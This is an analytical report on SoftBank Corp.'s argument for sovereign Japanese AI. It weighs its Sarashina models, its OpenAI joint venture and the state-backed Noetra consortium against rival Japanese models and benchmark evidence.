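# SoftBank Corp. and the case for sovereign Japanese AI

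## What SoftBank argues, and what would show it right

SoftBank Corp. is a Japanese mobile carrier that also sells cloud computing and AI services to businesses. Its revenue for the year to March 2026 was ¥7.04 trillion, according to SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings* (2026). Its subsidiary SB Intuitions builds AI models in Japan, and SoftBank's managers argue publicly that the country needs such models, and the computers to run them, for reasons of language, culture and economic security. This aim is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or its firms can develop, run and govern without depending on foreign permission. People disagree about how much of it has to be domestic. SoftBank News' *Keywords Explained* (2025) defines it as the ability to develop and operate AI inside one's own borders, in line with local law and cultural values, and mentions defence, healthcare and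 education as fields where control matters most.

Junichi Miyakawa, SoftBank Corp.'s president and chief executive, and Hironobu Tamba both argue for this position. When Tamba set out the argument in 2025, he ran SB Intuitions and led SoftBank's work on domestic models. By July 2026 he was president of Noetra, a new company that SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda founded to build a Japanese model with state support. The Next Web's *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (2026) reports that he left SoftBank for the job, but *日本AI机器人Noetra* (2026), published the same day by the Chinese financial site 中财网, describes him as still a SoftBank executive.

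### The carrier and its parent

SoftBank Corp., the telecom carrier, is easy to confuse with SoftBank Group Corp., the investment company that Masayoshi Son founded and still runs. At the end of March 2026, SoftBank Group held 40.1% of the carrier's voting rights and listed it as a subsidiary. The carrier's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) describes it as a core operating company that expands its business independently while drawing on the rest of the group.

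The two make their money differently. The carrier earns it mostly from phone contracts, business services, online shopping and payments, and forecast a net profit of ¥560 billion for the year to March 2027. The parent's results swing with the value of its holdings, among them the chip designer Arm and OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. It lost ¥1.1 trillion in the three months to September 2026, as Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, reported. Their aims differ too. Son (2026), in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, writes of leading the world in artificial superintelligence and mentions putting questions to ChatGPT many times a day. Sovereign AI for Japan is the carrier's argument. (Below, "SoftBank" means the carrier and "the Group" means the parent.)

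### How a country comes to have a model

A large language model, or LLM, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until it predicts text well. The number of parameters is a rough measure of the model's size. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers use to make more specialised ones. SB Intuitions calls its models Sarashina, and the largest it completed in the year to March 2025 has 460 billion parameters.

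The two main ways to get such a model are to train one from scratch or to take a foreign model and train it further, say on Japanese text. The second way produces an adapted model and costs far less than a from-scratch model. Adaptation in this sense requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Many of the best-known commercial models are closed, meaning that they stay on the developer's servers and customers send requests over the internet. This matters a good deal for the sovereignty argument, because the owner of a closed model can cut a customer off but the owner of an open-weight model can't disable a copy that someone has already downloaded. The licence may still limit what the holder can lawfully do with that copy.

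In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the "student") on text generated by a larger one (the "teacher"), such as questions with worked answers. The student is cheaper and faster than the teacher and keeps part of its ability. SB Intuitions used distillation, among other techniques, for Sarashina mini, which has 70 billion parameters.

### Three sovereignties and a law

The fullest statement of the case is an interview with Tamba, *Sovereign AI as a growth driver*, in SoftBank's Integrated Report 2025. The English edition came out on 31 October 2025, according to SoftBank's announcement, *Sovereign AI as a Growth Driver*. The report is for investors, so Tamba had to argue both that domestic AI is good for Japan and that it is good for SoftBank's shares.

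He divides sovereignty into three types and adds a fourth element:

- *Technology*: SoftBank develops its own LLM and controls what data the model learns from.
- *Data*: customers' data stays in AI data centres in Japan.
- *Operations*: domestic operators run those data centres.
- *Laws and regulations*: rules for developing and using AI rest on Japanese law and ethics.

A company can have some of these elements without the others. For example, a Japanese firm that downloads a foreign open-weight model and runs it in Osaka with its own staff has sovereignty over data and operations, but not over technology in Tamba's sense, because somebody else chose the training data. The fourth element differs from the rest because a company can follow national law but only the state can write it. The list also omits chips, so a company could satisfy every item with imported processors. This is a narrower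 idea of independence than the word "sovereign" suggests.

### Four arguments for a domestic model

Tamba argues that a model rooted in Japanese language and culture understands nuance, professional wording and business custom better than a foreign one. He adds that countries differ on what an AI should refuse to say and how they interpret copyright, so a model's "guardrails" (the controls on what it may output) have to fit the country. He calls this attention to law, norms and sentiment "a strength that only a homegrown LLM can achieve." As examples, he cites joint work with Chugai Pharmaceutical on a model for drug development and with Mizuho Financial Group on one for finance.

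SoftBank makes two claims. The first, that Sarashina handles Japanese well, is modest and easy to test. The second, that *only* a homegrown model can do so, is much stronger, and one foreign or adapted model that does equally well would refute it. The interview offers little evidence for either. Tamba says that SoftBank's own employees, who were used to ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini, gave Sarashina mini "tough" reviews at first, and that their satisfaction rose as his team updated it almost every week. He is candid about this but gives no figures, and a model that improves on its own earlier version may still trail the foreign ones. The point about guardrails holds up better because it concerns control as well as performance. A Japanese firm that uses a closed foreign model has to accept most of the developer's choices about what the model refuses. But the firm can change many of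 those choices in an open-weight model by training it further, so even this point doesn't quite justify building a model from scratch.

SB Intuitions built its 460-billion-parameter model to be a teacher, since by Tamba's own account it is too slow and costly for everyday business use. Customers will use its students, but good students need a good teacher. If that teacher belongs to someone abroad, a change in its licence or in foreign regulation could suddenly take away a Japanese developer's freedom to make new students, so SoftBank argues that Japan needs its own. SoftBank also plans to turn students back into teachers. SB Intuitions would combine several 70-billion-parameter models, each with its own expertise, into a "team of specialists" and train that into the next large model, on the way to one with about a trillion parameters.

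The risk is clear when the teacher is a closed model, because its owner can change the terms. It is smaller when the teacher is open-weight. If the owner changed the licence for future versions, a Japanese developer would keep its copy and every student already made from it, and would lose only the next version. That loss matters more the faster teachers go out of date. At the present pace of AI, a teacher probably goes out of date within a year or so, which supports Tamba's argument. But a domestic teacher that falls a year behind is no more useful for making students than a foreign one frozen a year ago, so SoftBank has to keep building, and keep up, to give the protection Tamba wants. He names no case in which a licence change stopped a Japanese developer, and such cases would strengthen his argument.

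Tamba's third argument is about business continuity. If an AI controls a manufacturer's production line, and a change in foreign law or international affairs suddenly restricts its use, the line could stop. He raises this risk in addition to the more familiar worry that confidential information might leak abroad.

Someone abroad could stop the line only if they could switch off the AI, the AI was in the control loop rather than just giving advice, and the factory had no fallback. Sovereignty addresses the risk of a foreign switch-off, but running the model locally removes most of that risk. A foreign open-weight model on a server in the plant would still work technically after its developer lost interest or its government imposed a ban, though a legal ban on use might bind a manufacturer that sells in that country. The factory example is therefore a good argument for domestic *operation*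 but a weaker one for domestic *training*. Domestic operation also doesn't protect against ordinary failures such as a power cut or a bad software update, which can stop a line just as well.

In the smartphone argument, Tamba recalls that Japanese carriers once had a strong position as platform providers, with handsets designed for their own networks and their own content services. When global smartphone operating systems and app stores arrived, control passed to foreign companies and Japan's "digital trade deficit" widened, meaning the excess of what it pays abroad for digital services over what it earns from them. He calls this a "bitter experience" that the carriers must not repeat with AI. In early 2026, a SoftBank division head named Orihara presented the company's AI strategy in a lecture series at the University of Tokyo. A Taiwanese news report on the lecture, *軟銀擴大AI布局 瞄準下一代數位基礎設施與社會應用*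 (吳, 2026), also linked domestic computing to the deficit.

This is an odd lesson to draw from that history, because the carriers had a domestic platform when the smartphone came, and customers left it for something they liked better. SoftBank itself brought the iPhone to Japan in 2008, and Tamba acknowledges that the company has until now excelled at introducing superior products from around the world. If the analogy holds, owning a Japanese platform will not be enough unless people choose it. The argument also fails to separate the country's losses from the carriers'. Tamba mentions protecting national interests together with taking "the initiative in business with our own hands." The two may well coincide, but a carrier could recover its old position while its customers paid more for a worse service.

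When asked how such an investment would pay for itself, he compared SoftBank to Japan's private railways, which built shops and housing along their lines and earned money before the tracks were finished. Miyakawa's statements in 2026 are mostly about business in this way. Presenting the annual results on 11 May, he said AI was entering a phase of "monetization," and the plan he presented aims to double "Cloud & AI" revenue by fiscal 2030. Coverager's *SoftBank CEO says society that coexists with AI is near* similarly quotes him describing 2026 as the year AI becomes part of everyday business. The argument about national risk comes mainly from Tamba.

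### Selling OpenAI while warning about dependence

The obvious objection is that SoftBank sells what it warns against. On 5 November 2025, five days after the English edition of Tamba's interview appeared, SoftBank (2025) announced a joint venture with OpenAI called SB OAI Japan. OpenAI owns half, and the other half belongs to a holding company owned 51% by SoftBank and 49% by SoftBank Group, so SoftBank's indirect interest is about a quarter. The venture was to sell "Crystal intelligence," a package of OpenAI's business products with installation and support, exclusively in Japan from 2026. SoftBank agreed to be its first user. By then, staff at the two SoftBank companies had made about 2.5 million customised versions of ChatGPT for their own work.

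The parent's stake is far larger. In February 2026 the Group agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI. This would bring its total to $64.6 billion and its share to about 13%, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It paid the last $10 billion on 1 October with proceeds from a bond issue, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese brief on the Group's November results. The money is the Group's, not the carrier's, but the carrier's controlling shareholder gains when OpenAI does well, including in Japan.

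SoftBank's reply is what it calls a multi-LLM strategy, in which it offers both foreign and domestic models and chooses between them according to how sensitive the customer's information is. In Tamba's account, excellent foreign models are a valid choice for summarising general information or drafting text. Sarashina becomes more suitable as the work involves more confidential or proprietary material, or requires more knowledge of Japanese law and custom. For clients that need expertise in their own industry, SoftBank would build a customised model on Sarashina. For the most sensitive data, which affects the national interest, it envisages a "sovereign AI" able to meet government certification.

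This does answer the charge of plain inconsistency, since a company can use foreign AI for some work and still want Japanese AI for critical work. The difficulty is where to draw the line. SoftBank describes Crystal intelligence as AI "deeply rooted in management and operational processes," which are surely among a company's more confidential affairs. Tamba himself says that sovereignty matters more once AI plays a core role in a business. By his own rule, a good part of what Crystal intelligence is for ought to run on Sarashina. The joint venture may address this through contracts or by keeping data in Japan, but it would still depend on a foreign model, and the production line in Tamba's example could still stop.

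The strategy also leaves SoftBank with a conflict of interest, because it advises the customer on which work is sensitive and has a stake in both products. Outsiders would need to know how much confidential work goes to each. They could not learn this from growth in "Cloud & AI" revenue, because SoftBank's plan for business customers relies on both sovereign cloud services and Crystal intelligence.

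### The DeepSeek question

The interviewer also asked Tamba why SoftBank's heavy spending should earn a return when DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had produced strong models with less funding than its rivals.

Tamba answered that DeepSeek proves his strategy right. He explained that after a foundation model finished its basic learning, developers used to tune it with questions and answers written by people. DeepSeek had the AI generate them instead, which made tuning more efficient and improved the model's reasoning on tasks with definite answers, such as mathematics. One AI trains another, as a teacher trains students. He argued that this works only if a powerful foundation model already exists, and that building one from scratch still takes large-scale investment in computing, which is why SoftBank's investment is important.

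This is partly right, because even when tuning is cheap, someone still has to pay for the foundation model. But the question was about the total cost, and SoftBank's interview includes no figure for what DeepSeek spent on its foundation model or what SB Intuitions spent on Sarashina. If foundation models are also getting cheaper, a competitor can more easily match a large early investment, which is what a shareholder would worry about.

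Showing that someone must build the foundation also doesn't show that SoftBank must. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a Japanese company can download one, tune it on Japanese material and sell the result without paying for the first and most expensive stage. Tamba can rightly answer that this would leave Japan dependent on a foreign teacher, but then his case rests entirely on the teacher–student argument, and DeepSeek's example does not support it.

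The answer is unsatisfying because it is hard to see which result would have counted against him. An expensive model's success would have shown the value of heavy investment, and he took a cheaper model's success to show the same. Comparing Japanese models built from scratch with adapted ones of similar size and date would test the claim. If the adapted models did as well at a fraction of the cost, independence would be the only remaining argument for building from scratch.

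The other claims can be put to the test in much the same way, though each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Only a homegrown model handles Japanese wording, norms and law this well | Sarashina beats foreign and adapted models in outside tests, including legal and office work | A foreign or adapted model does equally well |
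| Relying on a foreign teacher puts Japanese development at risk | Cases where a new licence or regulation stopped a Japanese developer | Open licences stay stable, and downloaded models go on yielding good students |
| Foreign AI could bring a factory to a halt | Cut-offs or outages abroad that stopped users in Japan while local systems kept running | Domestic services fail as often, or foreign models on local machines carry on |
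| A domestic platform would keep money in Japan | Payments abroad fall as customers move to Japanese services | Customers stay with foreign services, or the savings go on imported chips |
| The multi-LLM strategy protects sensitive work | Government and company contracts that place confidential tasks with domestic models | Customers run the same tasks on OpenAI's products |
| Strong models still need heavy investment in foundations | From-scratch Japanese models outperform cheaper adapted ones | Adapted models match them at much lower cost |

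## What Japanese companies have built

Japanese AI developers leave a public record of release notices, government contracts and model cards (the short technical descriptions that come with downloadable models). These usually show where a model came from, how large it is, when it was released and who agreed to try it. They are much weaker evidence of quality, because developers generally choose which tests to report, and a customer may agree to a trial to find out whether the model is any good. Still, the record is enough to check SoftBank's promises about Sarashina and to see that its rivals mean different things by a "Japanese" model.

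### Sarashina so far

SB Intuitions started work in August 2023. In June 2024 it released six models from two generations, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and promised one with 390 billion by March 2025 (SB Intuitions, 2024). In November 2024 it released Sarashina2-8x70B. It advertised the model as having 400 billion parameters and the highest scores on several Japanese tests, which it had run itself (SB Intuitions, 2024).

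Sarashina2-8x70B is a "mixture of experts," a model that contains several sub-networks and sends each piece of text through only some of them, so it costs less to run than its size suggests. labindex's *SB Intuitions*, a profile of the company's research, reports that the model has about 465 billion parameters and was built by "sparse upcycling." In this method, developers copy parts of a finished model several times and train the copies further as separate experts. SB Intuitions started from a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch, so the larger model is also Japanese in origin.

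It is unclear whether the 8x70B model is the 460-billion-parameter "teacher" that SoftBank reported completing in the same fiscal year. The sizes nearly match, but three days after the release, Tamba's slides for the communications ministry, *SB Intuitionsにおける開発動向及び国産LLMの必要性* (丹波, 2024), still showed the 390-billion-parameter model as work in progress, which suggests a second model. Researchers can examine the 8x70B model, but if the teacher is a separate, unreleased model, outsiders can judge it only by the models trained from it. Either way, SB Intuitions exceeded its size target on schedule.

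In July 2025, when SoftBank finished a computing cluster with over 4,000 Nvidia chips, SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. to Build the World's Largest AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025) set a deadline of March 2026 for the commercial launch of the 70-billion-parameter Sarashina mini. About 20,000 SoftBank employees had been trying the model since June. SoftBank also met this deadline, opening the model to business customers on 28 November through an API, which lets a customer's own software send text to the model and receive an answer (SoftBank, 2025).

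A third generation followed within months. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's internal AI platform Gennai, selected "Sarashina2 mini" for a trial in March 2026, but in May it signed a contract for "Sarashina3 mini." By July, SB Intuitions (2026) was describing the Sarashina3 series to students at a recruiting event as its latest release. Most known uses of Sarashina are in the public sector or at SoftBank itself. SB Intuitions' *"Sarashina" Utilized to Support Database Expansion for "G-Biz Portal"* (2026) reports that Sarashina helped expand the database behind a government website for businesses. In April, SoftBank (2026) announced Sarashina services for companies and local governments on a cloud platform in its own data centres. Weekly BCN's *ソフトバンク、「Cloud PF Type A」で国産生成AI「Sarashina」の提供を開始* (2026) reported their start on 30 June.

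The trillion-parameter model is the exception, because nothing in SoftBank's public announcements up to early December 2026 shows that it exists. Tamba stated the aim of building it in SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development* but set no date, so SoftBank hasn't missed a deadline.

The trillion-parameter goal has probably moved to Noetra. Tamba resigned as head of SB Intuitions in February 2026 "to focus on his expanded role at SoftBank Corp.," according to SB Intuitions' *Announcement of Change in Representative Director* (2026), and Yoshihisa Ijiri, its chief research officer, replaced him. In April, a Nikkei Asia headline listed by labindex linked the trillion-parameter figure to the new company. Meanwhile, SB Intuitions won a place in September in GENIAC, a state programme that supports Japanese AI development, with a plan for two-armed factory robots. According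 to its *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026), it will train a model on about 10,000 hours of manufacturing data and build a second one to predict when the robot is about to fail, so that a person can step in remotely. The company still wants the best Japanese-language performance of any domestic model, but it no longer mentions a parameter count.

### Small models and borrowed ones

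NTT, the former telephone monopoly, chose to build a small model. *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*, codenote's March 2026 survey of the field, describes NTT's tsuzumi 2 as a from-scratch model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a single Nvidia H100 processor. A hospital or town hall could run it on its own machine without sending data outside the building. NTT stresses both domestic origin and privacy in its marketing. On 13 October 2026, its regional company NTT West and the city of Ibaraki announced a trial of AI for administrative work in some primary and middle schools. クラウド Watch's *茨木市とNTT西日本、国産プライベートLLMを活用した小中学校向け校務AIの実証を開始* (2026) reports that the trial uses a "purely domestic" private LLM and will run until March 2027.

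SoftBank, by contrast, plans to keep building larger teacher models and to serve customers from its own data centres. If small models like NTT's prove good enough for most confidential office work, the case for a trillion-parameter teacher model gets weaker, at least for that market.

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, also trains its PLaMo models from scratch, and has done well with a narrow product. The company's *PFN's PLaMo Translate to Be Adopted by Japan's Government AI Project "Gennai"* (2025) presents its translation model as Japan-made AI good enough for administrative documents, and government staff have used it since December 2025. This is a more modest reason for domestic AI than SoftBank's, and officials can check it by reading the translations. Five municipalities in Hyogo are also testing PLaMo, in one of several local projects that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and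 Communications lists. Others use tsuzumi 2 in Hyogo and Nishinomiya and a SoftBank system at service counters in Fujieda.

NEC's approach is closest to SoftBank's. Its president, Takayuki Morita, describes NEC as one of the few Japanese companies able to build foundation models "entirely from scratch" and then install and run them, and gives economic security as a reason for having Japanese models. NEC's model is called cotomi. Fujitsu puts less emphasis on where its model comes from, having built Takane with the Canadian developer Cohere from one of Cohere's models. It markets Takane for specific tasks. In 2025 a central government agency tried using it to sort public comments by support or opposition and summarise them, and Electronics Media's *Takane LLM* reports that Fujitsu plans a service for policy and legislative work based on that trial. Rakuten, the online retailer, released Rakuten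 AI 3.0 in March 2026 with GENIAC's support. Rakuten (2026) presents it as a way to speed up AI development in Japan and calls it the country's largest high-performance AI model, though that description doesn't establish whether it was trained from scratch.

KDDI, SoftBank's other big rival in mobile, works with the Tokyo developer ELYZA, whose Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B is adapted from Meta's Llama. Adapting Llama saves them money, but they have to accept Meta's choices in the first stage of training and its licence terms. The licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model made from it to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. This is a small example of the foreign control that Tamba worries about, though much less serious than stopping development.

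### Sakana AI changes course

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up founded in 2023, has moved from one end of this range to the other. Its chief executive, David Ha, used to argue against building a giant model. He told the news agency AFP, in *Top Japan start-up Sakana AI touts nature-inspired tech*, that a new company was unlikely to succeed that way, especially in Japan, which is short of what big data centres need. Sakana planned to combine existing systems instead.

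Its first two product lines follow that plan. Fugu, launched in mid-2026, is an orchestration system in which a "conductor" model divides a job among models from other developers and assembles their work. Sakana AI has since trained a conductor on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, and found that it coordinated as well as before. The company wants to vary both the conductor and the models beneath it to suit customers' sovereignty requirements. Sovereignty here means being able to replace any one supplier. A customer could have that without any Japanese model in the system, so it is very different from Tamba's idea of controlling what the model learns.

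Sakana AI makes its Namazu models by adapting open-weight models, including ones from Meta and DeepSeek. The newest, introduced on 25 November in *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026), has 30 billion parameters and is based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Sakana did all the further training itself and plans to offer the model for customers to run on their own machines.

On 26 October, Sakana announced that it would train a model from scratch, provisionally named Sawara, as EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Names Sakana Sawara as Its Model Pretraining Project* (2026) reported. Training began in November. A small version should follow in early 2027 and a larger one later, but Sakana has not published the size of either. Its stated reason for training from scratch is control over the data and methods, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026).

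In remarks to TechCrunch summarised by Faisal (2026) in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*, Ha said manufacturing is the long-term aim, but he also sees a more immediate need in security work. He said open-weight models tend to be biased towards their creators and may refuse questions about Japanese politics. Government agencies also want to audit the training data, customise the model and run it on their own premises. Sakana has had a research contract with the Ministry of Defense since July.

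The audit is the best of these reasons. Further training is supposed to correct bias and refusals, and Sakana sells Namazu partly for that purpose. Any open-weight model can be customised and run locally. But even after further training, an agency can't know what data a foreign developer originally used unless that developer publishes it too. Ha claims less than SoftBank does. He expects Japan to keep using American systems and acknowledges that a domestic model alone won't end the country's reliance on foreign AI.

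| Model | Developer | Where training began | Main departure from SoftBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| tsuzumi 2 | NTT | From scratch | Small enough for one processor |
| PLaMo | Preferred Networks | From scratch | Sells specialised tools such as translation |
| cotomi | NEC | From scratch | Little; NEC also installs and runs the systems |
| Takane | Fujitsu | Cohere's model | Sells by the office task |
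| Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B | ELYZA, with KDDI | Meta's Llama | Skips the first stage of training |
| Namazu | Sakana AI | Models from Meta, DeepSeek and Nvidia | Changes its foreign base as better ones appear |
| Sawara | Sakana AI | From scratch, in training | Aims at manufacturing first, with a small version for customers' own premises |

### Whether an adapted model is Japanese

The government's practice so far favours a broad definition. The Digital Agency's notice on choosing models for Gennai, *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (デジタル庁, 2026), shows that the agency sought models "developed by domestic companies" that suit Japanese vocabulary and respect Japanese culture and values, but did not require them to be built from scratch. The seven it picked in March 2026 included ELYZA's Llama, according to the full list from Customer Cloud (2026), one of the winners. The state is also funding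 adaptation through GENIAC, which paid for some of the research behind Namazu Small.

There is a decent argument for building on an existing base model. Sakana points out that a model's performance doesn't depend only on the first stage of training, and that later stages give it much of its skill at particular jobs. A country with engineers who can do that later work has a real capability, and can switch to a better base model when one comes out. It also avoids the cost of training its own base model and can spend that money on something else.

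SoftBank uses "domestic" more strictly. In October 2025 it announced that its Large Telecom Model, an AI for the telecoms industry, had "evolved into" a domestic model because engineers had integrated Sarashina (SoftBank, 2025). This implies that the earlier version didn't count as domestic, although it was SoftBank's own product. NTT West's phrase "purely domestic" also implies that some domestic models are less purely so. Supporters of the stricter definition argue that a company that didn't choose a model's original training data can't fully account for what the model learned, and that it depends on someone else for the next version.

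When the agency signed contracts in May, the list from デジタル庁 (2026) had only five companies. KDDI and ELYZA were no longer on it, but neither was Customer Cloud, and Fujitsu's Takane, which derives from a Canadian model, was still there. The list doesn't include reasons, so it doesn't show that the agency now rejects foreign base models.

Both definitions of "domestic" are reasonable, but using one word for both causes trouble. A factory owner worried about losing access to a foreign model needs only a copy the factory can run itself, while a ministry that must audit training data needs to know where the training began. Buyers would learn more from labels such as "trained in Japan" and "adapted in Japan". Even a model built "from scratch" may have been trained partly on text that foreign models wrote, and release notices seldom make clear how much.

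### Noetra and its 44 investors

Noetra is an attempt to bring these separate projects together. SoftBank led its founding in April 2026, with Tamba in charge. On 30 June, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry chose the company, until then called Japan AI Foundation Model Development, for state support, according to TechNews 科技新報's *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026).

The ministry will provide ¥387.3 billion in the first year, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). The Next Web reports a promise of up to ¥1 trillion over five years, funded by bonds for Japan's green transition. The first-year sum equals more than half of Japan's AI infrastructure market in 2025, according to IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the market analyst Shinya Kato.

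Full-scale research began in July. The joint launch announcement by Noetra and its four core members gives a total of 44 investors. The Next Web reports four core members and "a further 44," which looks like a misreading. The participants include KDDI Research, Sakana AI, Rakuten, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks, so most of SoftBank's rivals in AI are now also its partners.

NTT is missing from the published list, and the announcement gives no reason. Having its own model can't fully explain NTT's absence, since NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks have their own models and still joined. The list names only 42 "major participating companies" and leaves out two investors, so NTT could in principle be one of those two, though it would be odd not to call NTT major.

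The roadmap has three stages:

- *From fiscal 2026* (the year to March 2027): a reasoning model with advanced Japanese, able to follow instructions and serve as the core of AI agents.
- *By fiscal 2028*: an "omni-modal" model that handles text, images, video and audio together.
- *Towards fiscal 2030*: "Real-world Native AI," which understands space and other physical properties well enough to work in real surroundings.

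Noetra "aims to build" the first-stage reasoning model in phases starting in fiscal 2026, but that wording doesn't commit it to finishing that year. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) gives fiscal 2026 as the expected date for a first public model, while The Next Web gives fiscal 2027. The schedule for the second stage is tight. Noetra's own data centre, which will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, should open in June 2028, leaving about ten months of fiscal 2028 to train on it. Until then Noetra will rent computing from providers in Japan. Miyakawa has said that SoftBank will supply infrastructure, so it may well earn money from a state-funded company it partly owns.

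The purpose has changed since Tamba's 2025 interview, when he argued mostly from language, confidential data and the carriers' loss of the smartphone platform. He now calls robots a "last chance" for Japan to matter in AI. The Next Web notes that Japan has close to 70% of the world market for industrial robots, while its attempts at a national chatbot never found much of an audience. The new argument is better in one respect, because it starts from something Japan has and others want. It is also partly an admission that the chatbots have struggled. Yet the first item on Noetra's roadmap is another language model with good Japanese, because a robot that takes instructions needs one, so its work will overlap with Sarashina, PLaMo and other Japanese models for the next year or two.

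### Whether the companies will share

The main reason for companies to pool their efforts is that skilled people are scarce. GENIAC (2026), reporting on a workshop held the day after the launch, describes a plan for about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026, many of whom Noetra must first hire and train. A separate research track under the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology will contribute its findings to the model. Kato writes that few people in Japan can build a foundation model from scratch, and that Noetra has put some of them in charge. Tamba manages the company, the head of Preferred Networks leads the joint research, and Ijiri, the new president of SB Intuitions, also works in Noetra's strategy office. Kato considers the technical side "on solid ground."

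Kato is much less sure about the investors. The model will need data from their factories, which each company treats as a trade secret, and many of them compete directly. They include three makers of industrial robots (Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries), three steelmakers (Nippon Steel, JFE and Kobe Steel) and three makers of machine tools. Kato thinks the companies may hold back their most valuable data, or they may hand it over and each demand a model suited to its own products, until the result is "optimal for no one." The business magazine FACTA is harsher. The headline of its article *「44社出資」の利害調整／後悔の予感しかない国策AI「ノエトラ」* (2026) refers to the task of reconciling 44 investors' interests and describes the project as promising nothing but regret.

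台灣產經新聞網 reports that companies will be able to train and use Noetra's models on their own manufacturing data inside a closed environment in Japan, which should reduce the fear of leaks. This does less to give companies a reason to share their data. The investors hold modest stakes, and Noetra plans to release its models to outsiders in stages, so a robot maker that keeps its best data to itself can expect to get the model anyway, improved by its competitors' data. Noetra could give contributors earlier access or better terms, but its launch announcement mentions no such rule.

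Kato expects the first sign of Noetra's discipline to be what it leaves out of the reasoning model. That would be a fair test of how well Noetra resists its investors' demands, but it would reveal little about whether they will share their factory data, because a language model can be good without it. The companies will face a more serious decision about sharing with the later models. Meanwhile, several are continuing their own projects, and Sakana announced Sawara only three months after Noetra's launch.

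## Do Japanese-built models handle Japanese better?

Tamba claims that only a homegrown model can master Japanese nuance, law and custom. That claim covers several abilities, and the evidence differs for each. Training on Japanese text clearly makes a model better at questions about Japan. It does much less for reasoning and mathematics, even when the questions are in Japanese. Foreign models adapted to Japanese do about as well on Japanese knowledge as models built from scratch. Little independent evidence exists about SoftBank's newest model, Sarashina3 mini. A government trial might supply some, but it had no published results by early December 2026.

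### How a Japanese benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Marking is easy for arithmetic or multiple choice and much harder for an essay or an email, so Japanese MT-Bench, a widely used test, uses another AI model as the judge. It has eight categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, the humanities and extracting facts from a text. The model being tested holds a short conversation on each question, and the judge compares its replies with a reference answer and gives a mark, usually out of ten. The final score is the average of these marks.

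Only part of that score reflects the model's Japanese, since a model can also gain marks by getting better at algebra or Python. The score also depends on which model judges the answers. The Swallow Project, a research team that adapts models to Japanese and runs an independent leaderboard, switched its judge to GPT-5.2 in May 2026 to mark wrong answers and invented facts more accurately. The project's scores under an earlier GPT-4 judge were lower than those on other leaderboards, according to its *About evaluation*. Two equally good models may therefore score 7.8 on one leaderboard and 7.5 on another.

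AI judges also disagree with people. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), which develops the LLM-jp family of models, has a test called jculture with questions on topics such as the size of a *shinsho*, a standard Japanese paperback. In informal results from NII (2025), human judges scored an LLM-jp-3 model at 2.69 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 at 2.65, practically a tie. An AI judge put the Japanese model well ahead, at 2.75 to 2.29.

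### Beating GPT-4o

NII's LLM-jp-4, released in April 2026 and trained from scratch on about 11.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), outscored three foreign models on Japanese MT-Bench. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 7.82 and the 8-billion version 7.54, according to NII's *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7.29, its open-weight gpt-oss-20b 7.33, and the Chinese Qwen3-8B 7.14.

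The gap between 7.82 and 7.29 is about half a point out of ten, averaged over all eight categories. It might come from slightly better answers in every category, or from much better answers in mathematics alone. A gain in mathematics alone is quite possible, because LLM-jp-4 is a "thinking" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and GPT-4o is not. On llm-jp-eval, a broader collection of Japanese tests, LLM-jp-4 scores only about the same as gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, which also reason before answering.

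GPT-4o was also old by then. The version on the Swallow leaderboard dates from August 2024. LLM-jp-4 came out twenty months later, a month after OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. So the result shows that a public institute can build a small, open model at about the level of a leading commercial one from 2024. Such a model is useful to a hospital that wants to run AI on its own machines, but the result is very weak evidence of how it compares with the best models of late 2026. Comparisons still often use GPT-4o. The survey by codenote lists a model from the Japanese developer Stockmark with 90% accuracy against GPT-4o's 88%, and describes one of ELYZA's adapted models as equal to GPT-4o.

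Preferred Networks compares its PLaMo models with more recent competitors. codenote relays a claim that PLaMo 2.2 Prime equals GPT-5.1 on JFBench, a test of following instructions in Japanese. Classmethod's *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime* reports that the company compares that newer model with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.6-27B and gpt-oss-120b, which are similarly priced. This comparison is fair for a buyer with a fixed budget, though GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku are their makers' smaller models.

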